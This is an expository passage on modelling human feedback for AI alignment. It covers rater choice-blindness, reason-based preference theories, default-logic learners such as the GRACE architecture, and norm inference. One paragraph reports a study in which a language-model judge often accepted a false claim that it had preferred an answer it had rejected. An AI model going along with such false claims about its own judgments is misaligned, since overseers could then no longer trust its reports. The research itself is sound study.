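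Wu tried this with AI preference labels. Fifty raters each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. Four times, the page that asked for an explanation displayed the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it. This is how they responded to the 200 switches:

| Rater's explanation | Switches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the switch | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praised details about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
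| Fitted the answer they had rejected | 42 (21%) | Praised a list of steps that only the rejected answer contained |
| Fitted either answer | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One rater chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Wu reports that raters missed 91% of the switches, but this figure overstates how often they made up reasons. They clearly defended the wrong answer in 21% of cases, and more often they gave reasons that fitted their real choice. Some may have noticed the switch and assumed they had clicked the wrong button. The experiment also does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary rating platform records the original click.

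It does show that a rater's explanation may reveal little about why they made a choice. A developer who asks raters why they switched from B to A might get a fluent answer from someone who had chosen A both times. Wu also notes earlier experiments in which people's later preferences shifted towards the choices they had been tricked into defending, so asking raters to explain a choice could itself change their minds.

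Using language models as judges does not reliably avoid this. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when the conversation still included its earlier reasoning, but 51.7% of the time when it included only its choice. Six of the other models almost always objected in both cases.

### Can a reason justify a judgment that it did not cause?

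The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason *why* they did it. This suggests a reply to the evidence about invented reasons. Suppose that, only because it is on the right of the screen, a rater picks the answer that warns about wild mushrooms. Asked why, the rater says that nobody can identify a mushroom safely from a photo. That doesn't explain the click, but it is still a good reason to prefer the warning, and anyone can check it. Similarly, a proof is no weaker if the mathematician first believed the theorem on a hunch.

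What a developer needs therefore depends on what the feedback is for. A developer who wants to predict the rater's next click needs the cause, because the rater will probably keep favouring answers on the right, while one who wants to know which answer is better needs the justification. The experiments on stockings and faces are strong evidence against using stated reasons to predict clicks, but much weaker evidence against using them to judge which answer is better.

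This reply doesn't justify trusting every stated reason. If people can defend either answer equally easily, a rater's ability to give a reason is no evidence that the rater is right, so someone has to assess the reason itself. A second rater could easily look up the facts and reject the praise for the answer about Lucifer. But when the judgment depends on a contested value, the second rater may find a reason weak only because they disagree with its conclusion.

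A reason that did not cause a rater's first choice can still guide later ones. The developer could test this by telling the rater that an expert has examined the mushroom itself and confirmed that it is safe. A rater who meant what they said should now accept the answer about frying it in butter. If the rater still picks the warning and gives a different reason, the developer has learned that the judgment did not depend on the first reason.

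## How would a model of feedback based on reasons work?

A Boltzmann model that gives each answer a fixed reward can't predict that a rater will stop preferring the mushroom warning once an expert has examined the mushroom, because the model doesn't represent why the rater preferred it. A model based on reasons has to represent the reason separately from the preference, so that the preference can change when the reason no longer applies.

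### Reasons as properties that count

Franz Dietrich and Christian List start from the idea that people notice some properties of their options and ignore the rest. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, split a preference into two parts. The first is the person's motivational state, M, the set of properties that count for them at the moment. The second is a weighing relation, which ranks bundles of properties. A person likes option x at least as much as option y when

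{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high in the weighing relation".

The user deciding whether to tell a client about a colleague's illness shows how this works. Suppose two properties could matter: the email wins a deadline extension (E), and it betrays a confidence (C). The email with the sentence has both properties, and the email without it has neither. Suppose also that the user's weighing relation, from best to worst, is

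{E} > { } > {E, C} > {C}

The user would like the extension, but not at the price of betraying the colleague. What the user does depends on which properties count.

| Properties that count | Email with the sentence | Email without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E only | {E} | { } | Keep the sentence |
| C only | {C} | { } | Delete it |
| E and C | {E, C} | { } | Delete it |
| Neither | { } | { } | Indifferent |

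A user who kept such sentences last month and deletes them now may have moved from the first row to the third. In that case, their weighing relation hasn't changed. They would always have ranked silence above an extension won by betrayal, but last month they didn't think about the betrayal. Dietrich and List give the example of someone who used to choose rich food but, after having gallstones, chooses food by whether it is healthy.

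This kind of change needs no new information, since the user may have known all along that the colleague spoke in confidence. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) contrast it with the standard theory, in which people's basic preferences are fixed and they change their minds about what to do only when they learn something. The standard theory can explain the rater who read about poisonous mushrooms, but it explains the email user less easily.

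The model also predicts what a user who cares about both properties will do in new cases. Once the illness is public, the email with the sentence has only property E, so the user will keep the sentence. A mention of the colleague's divorce has property C, so the user will delete it.

This theory is flexible, but it does not fit every pattern of preferences, because it rests on two axioms that a person could violate. The first is that people are indifferent between options that share all the properties that count. The second is that when a new property starts to count, a person's preference between two options that both lack it stays the same. Suppose the user begins to care about avoiding jargon, and neither draft contains any. If that alone makes the user switch from deleting the sentence to keeping it, the user has violated the second axiom. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based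 theory of rational choice*, describe the two axioms as necessary and sufficient for a single weighing relation to represent a person's preferences as their reasons change.

### Properties of the context

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, extend the theory to properties that depend on the situation. An apple is big whatever else is in the bowl, but whether it is the last apple depends on the other fruit. They imagine a guest called Polite Pauline, who cares first about not taking the last fruit of its kind and then about size. Offered two small apples and a big banana, Pauline takes a small apple. If someone else eats one of the apples, both remaining fruits are the last of their kind, so Pauline takes the banana. No ranking of the fruits could produce both choices, but one ranking of bundles does:

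{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}

Another guest, Weak-willed William, chooses as Pauline does unless the bowl contains a chocolate-covered fruit. The smell then makes him forget his manners, and he takes the biggest fruit. So the contents of the bowl change which properties count for William. The same properties always count for Pauline, although whether a fruit has one of them depends on what else is in the bowl.

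This distinction suggests two explanations for a user who deletes the sentence about the illness only when a manager is watching. The user may always care about looking bad, but the email can make them look bad only if someone sees it. Or the manager's presence may remind the user that the colleague spoke in confidence. Now suppose the manager announces that confidences don't matter. If the first explanation is right, the user can put the sentence back without looking bad, but if the second is right, the user may still delete it.

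To stop modellers from inventing such explanations at will, Dietrich and List require the same properties to count in any two situations with the same context properties. A modeller can't claim that confidentiality counted on Monday but not on Tuesday without identifying a difference between the two situations.

### Reasons as rules with priorities

Dietrich and List mainly study motivating reasons, which explain what a person prefers. They distinguish these from normative reasons, which bear on what the person ought to prefer. The danger of reckless driving is a normative reason to slow down, even for a driver who doesn't care about it. Someone who corrects an assistant often has a normative reason in mind, because they think the assistant should have acted differently regardless of what it was trained to pursue.

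The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for such reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use it as the basis for an AI system that learns from corrections. In this logic, a reason is a default rule of the form X → Y, meaning that the fact X counts in favour of doing Y. Two such rules could apply to the email:

- Rule 1: mentioning the illness would win an extension → mention it.
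- Rule 2: the colleague spoke in confidence → leave it out.

The rules can have priorities. To find out what to do, the system looks for a set of rules that contains every rule passing the following checks, and no others:

1. The fact in the rule holds.
2. Following the rules in the set doesn't rule out what this rule recommends.
3. No rule with higher priority, whose fact also holds, recommends something incompatible.

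Horty calls such a set a proper scenario. In the email example, both facts hold, and the email can't both mention the illness and omit it. If neither rule has priority, Rule 1 alone and Rule 2 alone are each proper scenarios, and the logic permits either choice. If Rule 2 has priority, Rule 1 fails the third check, and the only proper scenario is Rule 2 alone.

Rule 1 remains in the system even when Rule 2 overrides it. If the colleague makes the illness public, the fact in Rule 2 is no longer true, and Rule 1 immediately applies again. Colin's reasons for writing his book applied again in the same way when his wife released him from his promise.

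### Learning from one correction

Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) inspired Baum and colleagues' method for learning rules. Each correction contains what the system should have done and the reason for it.

Suppose an assistant knows only Rule 1 and mentions the illness. The user objects that it should have left the illness out because the colleague spoke in confidence. The assistant checks whether it has a rule linking that fact to leaving the illness out. It doesn't, so it adds Rule 2. It then places Rule 2 above every rule it had acted on, in this case just Rule 1. If the assistant had known both rules but had chosen Rule 1 at random because neither had priority, the same correction would only have placed Rule 2 above Rule 1.

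In the Boltzmann model, a single deletion was only weak evidence that disclosure bothered the user. In the model based on reasons, a one-sentence correction settles every later conflict between these two rules. The assistant has no way to doubt the correction, so it learns the priority just as firmly if the user has misremembered and the colleague never asked for secrecy.

### What happened when a robot learned this way

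Baum and colleagues designed their system for a simulated robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the robot may knock someone in if it crosses while they are on the bridge. When the robot fails in a duty, a "moral judge" names the duty and the fact that gave rise to it. The robot's rules then filter out impermissible actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning chooses among the rest.

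Dargasz built the first working version, on a seven-by-seven grid, in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). The judge was a program with built-in rules. It taught the robot to avoid pushing people off the bridge, to rescue anyone in the water, and to put rescue first when the two conflicted. After 100 episodes of feedback, the robot had learned both rules and which took priority.

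Over 1,000 test episodes, the robot delivered every parcel and did what the judge had taught it to do. It made a rescue in all 631 episodes in which somebody ended up in the water, and it pushed people off the bridge 44 times, exactly as often as it detected a conflict between its duties.

Dargasz compared it with a robot that learned only from rewards. This robot's score combined deliveries, pushes and rescues, weighted so that the highest-scoring behaviour would always put ethics before deliveries. It pushed nobody and made a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait for them.

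Learning from rewards worked better on this map. Dargasz defends the judge's priority, arguing that the judge didn't know how long a person could stay afloat. But the same rule produced worse results when drowning was more likely. In another test, every episode began with one person in the water and another blocking the way, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the second person in. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot made 761 rescues and 456 pushes over 1,000 episodes. When the chance was 30%, it made 413 rescues and 450 pushes. A judge who saw those figures might well reverse the priority, but the robot couldn't, because its rules ignored how likely a rescue was to succeed.

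The reason-based robot had a clearer advantage when the map changed. Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, and both robots then missed most rescues. The reason-based robot recovered after Dargasz retrained only the network that carried out rescues, while the other robot needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four people, the reason-based robot still delivered every parcel and made 568 rescues over 577 episodes in which someone fell in. Calculating the other robot's weight for that map took longer than the two-hour limit. The timeout counts against that way of setting the weight, but not against rewards in general.

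The robot could have the right rule and still fail to follow it. In one map, a person stood permanently on the left bridge. When Dargasz moved this person to the right bridge, the robot pushed people 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. It still had the rule against pushing, but the network that predicted collisions had learned the person's old position.

The judge and the robot also disagreed about what the rule required. The judge objected whenever the robot moved on an occupied bridge, while the robot's networks had learned only to avoid actual collisions. Feedback couldn't fix this because the robot already had the rule the judge cited, so it ignored the complaint. The judge could teach the robot that it shouldn't push people, but the robot learned what counts as pushing from a reward that Dargasz had written by hand.

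### GRACE and the therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) generalises the design to other AI systems, including language models. GRACE's moral module uses Horty's logic to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original AI system, chooses the most useful action of a permissible kind. A guard then checks the action and can block it. A moral advisor, such as a user or a committee of experts, plays the part of the judge.

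The paper's example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It should protect private information, and it should follow patients' explicit wishes, which take priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is private and the patient has expressed no wish, so only the privacy rule applies and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and places it above privacy.

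The patient then sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule now conflicts with the rule about wishes, and nobody has said which matters more, because the first correction ranked the new rule only above the rule the assistant had followed at the time. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the patient's wish, and the decision-making module chooses. This is cautious, since it doesn't assume that safety outweighs a patient's wishes, but an assistant that has just learned to report self-harm may still keep quiet if the patient asks it to.

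Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how much the moral module reduces performance and to test whether the system can take advice from real human overseers.

### When reasons don't settle the choice

In GRACE, a conflict may remain because nobody has ruled on it yet, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some conflicts remain because the person has no answer to give. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good.

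One proposed model divides human decisions into three stages: evaluate, commensurate, and decide. First, several evaluation procedures each judge the options by a single standard, such as honesty or helpfulness. A commensuration procedure then combines these judgments into an overall ranking, as far as the person can compare them in that situation. Finally, a decision procedure uses the ranking to choose an option, even if the ranking has gaps.

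Here are some invented scores for three drafts of the email.

| Draft | Candour to the client | Loyalty to the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the illness | 3 | 0 |
| Gives no reason for the delay | 1 | 3 |
| Blames an imaginary power cut | 0 | 3 |

The second draft is better than the third, since it is equally loyal and more candid. But a user who has no way to trade candour against loyalty can't rank the first draft against the second. The decision procedure could pick either of them or ask for help, but it shouldn't pick the third.

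A gap like this can look like a tie in the data, because the user may choose each of the first two drafts half the time. One way to tell a gap from a tie is to improve one draft slightly. Suppose that when an apology is added to the second draft, the user chooses the new version over the original 95% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 infers that the apology is worth ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 units of reward. Because the model treats the first two drafts as tied, it also predicts that the user will choose the apologetic version over the draft that mentions the illness 95% of the time. But an apology doesn't help the user compare candour with loyalty, so the user may still choose the apologetic version only about half the time.

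Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that evaluations are simple features of a text. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributes to it. Similarly, whether a sentence betrays a confidence depends on what the colleague said and who already knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their framework as a description of people, not a design for AI, and add that people often act out of habit without going through its stages.

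### Who supplies the list of reasons?

To use Dietrich and List's theory, a modeller has to list the properties that might matter to a choice. If the list may include properties such as "is this particular email in this particular situation", the theory can explain any choices. Dietrich and List reply that the standard theory has the same weakness, which Broome found in redescribing options. With a sensible list, some choices would contradict their theory. They compare writing the list to choosing the variables for a statistical analysis. Their reply shows that their theory is no worse than the standard one in this respect, but it doesn't tell a developer what to put on the list.

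The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that the theory doesn't explain what makes a property count. Suppose someone chooses coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. The choice fits a preference for red cups just as well. One could say that a property counts when it is the person's reason, but then the theory can't also explain what reasons are. That is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants such an explanation, but a developer can learn more about the person's reason by offering the coffee in a blue cup and seeing whether they still choose it.

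Schwarz's other objection matters more for feedback. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it will rain whether or not you carry one, and you care about staying dry. People will often give reasons like this when they explain their ratings. A user might say that the assistant should have left out the colleague's illness because the client gossips. If the assistant learns "the client gossips → leave out the illness" as a rule, it will keep leaving out the illness even after the colleague has told everyone. It needed to learn that the gossip mattered because the illness was secret.

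Baum and colleagues don't have to list every reason in advance, because the judge supplies them case by case. But their robot starts with a list of which movements count as a rescue or as waiting. It also starts with labels for the facts that might matter, such as "someone is in the water", so the judge can only cite facts that the system can already recognise.

### Can choices alone identify someone's reasons?

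Dietrich and List accept that more than one set of reasons can explain the same choices. In the email example, a user who cares only about the confidence deletes the sentence, and so does one who also cares about the extension. A developer could tell these users apart by offering drafts that all keep the confidence and differ only in whether they win the extension. It is harder to explain why a user has switched from keeping the sentence to deleting it. The user may have started to care about the confidence, or may always have cared about it and now give it more weight relative to the extension. Both explanations fit the same choice between the draft with the sentence and the draft without it.

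Dietrich and List suggest preferring the simpler explanation, or using other evidence, such as what people say. They think people may know which properties they are considering better than they know why they are considering them. That is plausible, though the raters who defended answers they hadn't chosen are a reason for caution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise suspect that decisions alone reveal too little about the concepts people use to evaluate things, and suggest drawing on what language models learn from text.

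Reward models have this problem too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, or they may assign a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. The data fit both explanations, and modellers rule out the second because it is absurd. Still, a model with changing reasons has more to estimate than one with a fixed reward function. The default-logic systems avoid much of the difficulty because the judge states the reason, but this doesn't help when people give feedback without a reason, such as a thumbs-down.

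### Can the models work beyond small worlds?

With ten properties, there are 1,024 possible bundles and more than half a million pairs of bundles to compare. Nobody could learn a ranking of these bundles from one user's feedback without further assumptions. If no more than two properties ever count at once, 190 comparisons are enough, but how realistic that assumption is depends on the task.

The logic has a similar problem, because Baum and colleagues' method checks every possible set of rules, and 30 rules make more than a billion sets. But rules whose conditions don't hold can be left out first. If only five rules remain, there are 32 sets to check.

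Connecting the rules to the world is harder. A programmer can list the movements that count as a rescue on a small grid, but no one can list all the sentences that would betray a confidence, so GRACE would need something like a language model to recognise them. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's check may be "probabilistic at best" in some settings. Recognition errors can lead to bad behaviour even when the rules are right, as with the robot that pushed people 438 times.

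Real judges will also disagree. Dargasz's judge was a program that never contradicted itself, and Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future work. Suppose one manager tells the email assistant that confidences matter more than extensions, and another tells it the opposite. The learning method would place each rule above the other, which the logic forbids. The assistant would have to know which manager has the authority to decide, or whether the firm has a rule that both should follow.

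## How would a model of feedback based on norms work?

When two managers give an email assistant opposite orders about a colleague's illness, their firm may already have a rule on the matter. Few offices write such rules down, so the assistant would have to learn it from what people do and what they correct. To do that, it needs some idea of when a group has an unwritten rule.

### What makes a rule a social norm?

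The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know about it and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe enough other people follow it and enough expect them to do the same. Some members must also believe that the people who expect this might punish them for breaking the rule.

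If the email user deletes mentions of the illness because of a norm like this, they will stop once they discover that everyone else in the office tells clients about illnesses, even if their feelings about the colleague haven't changed. Bicchieri distinguishes such norms from moral rules, which people may follow whatever others do.

Bicchieri also uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player who cares only about money always defects. A norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, but would rather defect than be the only one to cooperate. The same norm follower can therefore cooperate in one round and defect in another, depending on what they expect the other player to do, and an observer who doesn't know what they expected will struggle to see why.

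A norm can shape behaviour even when nobody seems to follow it. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that neighbours couldn't offer help. Accepting help would have obliged them to return the favour. Someone who recorded only their actions would see no favours repaid and might conclude that the Ik had no norm of returning favours.

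### Measuring norms separately from preferences

One way to avoid this problem is to ask people what others consider acceptable. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, had participants rate how socially appropriate each possible action in a dictator game would be. Participants earned money if their rating matched the most common one, so they had an incentive to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinion. Paying for agreement suits this question because a norm is something people agree on, although it distorts the answers when raters are asked what they themselves like.

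Krupka and Weber compared versions of the game that framed the same final splits differently. For example, a dictator who starts with $10 and gives away $2 ends up with as much as one who starts with $5 and takes $3 from the other player. Participants rated actions differently when the dictator could take money. Krupka and Weber then modelled the dictator's choice with

utility = value of the money + k × appropriateness

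where k measures how much people care about the norm. This model predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the game, including ones from earlier published experiments, and the importance of the norm relative to money stayed fairly constant.

Because the ratings came from a separate task, this is a good answer to the worry that a modeller can explain any choice by inventing a norm. But the model still weighs the norm against money, so it can't represent an exclusionary reason, which would stop the person from counting the money at all.

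### Inferring a norm from corrections

People already correct AI systems, so inferring norms from their corrections could avoid the cost of surveys. To do this, a learner needs a list of possible rules and an estimate of how likely the corrections would be if each rule were in force. It can then apply Bayes' rule, as in the reward-rational model, but pool the evidence from everyone who might share the norm.

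Suppose the assistant mentions a colleague's illness in drafts for five users, and all five delete it. If the office has a norm against this, which users enforce 95% of the time, the probability of five deletions is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If there is no norm and each user is as likely to delete the sentence as to keep it, the probability is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. An assistant that had thought the norm only 10% likely should now think it 73% likely. A separate reward model for each user would have only one deletion to learn from. However, the five users might just dislike such sentences, so the assistant should also check whether these users object when co-workers send them similar ones.

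Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner along these lines, though it learned by watching other agents and received no corrections. The agents ate apples in a simulated orchard beside a river, and the apples grew back more slowly as the river became dirtier. Each norm was a yes-or-no test of an agent's history. A prohibition might forbid entering another agent's territory to take apples. An obligation had a trigger and a deadline. For example, an agent might have to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted.

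The learner's inputs were the others' actions, a model of how the orchard worked and a list of 68 possible norms. For each norm, it calculated

P(action | norm) ∝ exp(value of the action if the norm holds)

where breaking a norm lowers the value. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. So the method keeps the standard account of how people choose, and changes what the learner is trying to find out.

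The learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and it learned most of them within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that learners without such a model have needed. On average it found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it came to believe in were real. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. It also tended to miss a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, which the learner took as evidence against the duty.

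Corrections could help with both mistakes. Nobody would object if the learner moved beside a very dirty river, and somebody might well scold a farmer who hadn't paid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments, but they point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply.

### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

A learner may not need a list of fully stated rules if it already knows what people want. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward function, a model of the environment and some demonstrations. They ask which options must have been forbidden for the demonstrations to make sense. Under their model,

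P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Σ exp(reward of each permitted path)

and a forbidden path has a probability of 0. Forbidding an attractive path that nobody took makes the paths people did take more probable. The algorithm therefore looks for the constraint that rules out the most probable behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. It adds constraints one at a time until another would barely improve the fit. Without some such limit, the best explanation would be that everything the person didn't do was forbidden.

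In a test with 16 volunteers, Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward function from people walking across an empty floor. They then put an obstacle in the way. The algorithm inferred from the new routes that something was in the middle of the floor, though it also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

An obstacle isn't a norm, but Scobee and Sastry's method treats the two alike. Their example of a car includes both a speed limit and the limits of its engine, and a learner with a more powerful engine should still obey the speed limit. Their method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so if a user forgets to delete the sentence once, the algorithm can no longer infer a rule against it.

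The method also depends heavily on knowing the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that researchers usually assume the reward is known because different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour.

### A rule or a high cost?

Suppose the user deletes the sentence about the illness three times, as the benefit of leaving it in rises from 1 to 3 to 6 units. The user may have a rule against passing on medical details without consent, and follow it 95% of the time however large the benefit. Or the user may attach a fixed penalty to disclosure and choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The table gives the probability of deletion under each explanation.

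| Situation | Cost of 2 | Rule | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Benefit of 3 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Benefit of 6 | 0.018 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| All three deletions | 0.004 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Later: benefit of 20 | Almost 0 | 0.95 | 0.00005 |
| Later: benefit of 6, colleague consents | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

The three deletions are strong evidence against a cost of 2, but they do not favour the rule over a cost of 10. Picking a cost of 10 after seeing the data may seem unfair, so the modeller can instead begin by treating every cost from 0 to 20 as equally likely. The average probability of the three deletions is then 0.69, which puts the rule slightly ahead.

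The explanations predict different choices in the last two rows. At a benefit of 20, someone with a cost of 10 will almost certainly leave the sentence in, while the rule-follower will still delete it. But a modeller who sees another deletion can account for it by raising the cost to 30, so consent is a better test. Once the colleague agrees, the rule no longer applies and the user leaves the sentence in for its benefit, while a fixed cost of disclosure stays as high as before. A cost that applied only without consent would also pass this test, but only because the modeller had built the rule's condition into it.

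### Rules about the order of events

"Don't mention the illness until the colleague consents" is a rule about the order of events, so nobody can tell from the email alone whether it breaks the rule. Linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, can state such rules exactly.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, try to recover formulas of this kind from behaviour. Their method takes records of what someone did, a model of the environment and a vocabulary of basic facts, such as "the room is clean". It needs no reward function and has no likelihood in the usual sense. It scores a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one would have to ignore for the formula to hold, with later steps counting for less. If a rule says the room must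 always be clean and it is dirty for two steps out of ten, the violation cost is about 2. A good formula is short and has a much lower violation cost for the observed behaviour than for random behaviour.

In one test, an agent kept trying to reach a good state but succeeded only 1% of the time. A search based only on what had happened found the right formula, "always good", in 2 of 20 runs, while a search based on what the agent had tried to do found it in all 20. This matters for feedback because people often try to correct a system and fail.

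A second test involved a cleaning robot whose true instruction was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never recovered that instruction, but it found simpler formulas, such as "the room is always clean", that described the behaviour at least as well. The more demanding version of the search took about nine hours for a world with 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that a reward function could have represented the goal in both tests.

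Formulas are more useful when norms conflict. In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this by letting a robot temporarily suspend a norm, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping rooms clean, 5 to not talking over people, 200 to avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 to not letting people get injured. The robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest total penalty.

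This brings back a kind of exchange rate. If later steps counted as much as earlier ones, suspending the norm on damage for 200 steps would be as bad as suspending the one on injury for a single step. But the robot can still report which norm it suspended and when, so a person who disagrees knows what to correct.

### Why trivial rules can be informative

Many norms have no obvious purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if breaking it does nobody any direct material harm. One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. During one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. An AI system designed only to make good arrows would drop most of these practices. But the group treats them as rules, and mocks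 one man whose arrows are too long and have bright feathers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its important ones. In their simulations, members of a group of 100 met in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. A third party then broke a rule unless the bystander was a "punisher", who would punish the violation. If the rule was important, the potential victim gained 1 when the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise. So staying in the group was worthwhile only if more than half its members were punishers.

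Each member's input was a count of the punishers they had met. The estimated chance that the next bystander would punish was

punishers seen / (punishers seen + non-punishers seen)

with starting values of 1.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.6. A member whose first bystander fails to punish lowers the estimate to 1.2 / 3, or 0.4, and may leave a perfectly good group. After ten meetings with six punishers, the estimate is 7.2 / 12, or 0.6. Silly rules provide these extra meetings at little risk.

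In simulations where 60% of members were punishers and members lost little by showing they would punish, about 75% of the groups in which nine interactions in ten involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When only 40% were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner than those with few. The advantage of silly rules disappeared when members lost a lot by enforcing rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement.

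Similarly, if users object whenever the assistant signs off with "Cheers", the assistant learns how readily they correct breaches of any rule, which makes their silence easier to interpret. Suppose nobody objects to three mentions of a colleague's holiday. If there is a rule against such mentions and users correct 90% of breaches, the probability of that silence is 0.001. If they correct only 10%, it is 0.73, so the assistant learns almost nothing about whether the rule exists.

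The assistant shouldn't infer that sign-offs matter a great deal, though. People might correct them more often than breaches of confidence because every email has one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system that treats all enforced rules as equally important will make bad choices when it can't follow them all. It will also predict that dress codes vary as little between places as rules against speeding do.

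Researchers have started to use silly rules to test language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words, that a model has to learn from a community's reactions. The norms are unlikely to appear in the model's training data, so a model that follows them probably learned them from the reactions.

### When feedback about feedback is wrong

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how to interpret a correction. But suppose the user says, "I delete those sentences to keep emails short", and the assistant stops treating the deletions as evidence about privacy. Two months later, the user realises that length was never the reason. The user's explanation of the feedback was mistaken, so the assistant should reinterpret the old deletions.

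AI researcher Abram Demski's 2020 research agenda, "Learning Normativity", centres on this problem. Demski's main example was language. Fluent speakers recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and they can't state all the rules. What people say, what they judge to be correct and what grammar books prescribe are all evidence about correct usage, and children learn to speak correctly even though any of these can be wrong. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up, connects this to the danger that optimising an imperfect score amplifies its flaws.

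A learner could use further feedback to learn how to interpret feedback, but people can be wrong about that too, so it would need another level, and then another. Demski wanted a single learner that could accept corrections at every level. The proposed design used a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random among the better options from a source that is probably safe, instead of taking the highest-scoring option. Each option would include a way of scoring options, a source of safe ones and a setting for how selective to be. The system would use these to choose new options, and repeat the process until another round made no difference.

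Demski thought the design's main failing was that it made the effect of each piece of feedback permanent. It could learn better ways to interpret feedback, but it couldn't use them to revise what it had already learned from the user's deletions. People may also judge abstract questions about how to learn poorly, even when they can judge particular emails well. If so, a system with a rough but sensible way of interpreting feedback might do well enough without all the levels.

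### Applying a rule to a case nobody foresaw

Even a norm that everyone understands leaves some cases open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on two handicaps that rule-makers face, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". People in an office with a norm against passing on medical details may never have imagined that a colleague with a contagious illness would have lunch with a client. They may also never have decided how much privacy they would give up to protect someone's health.

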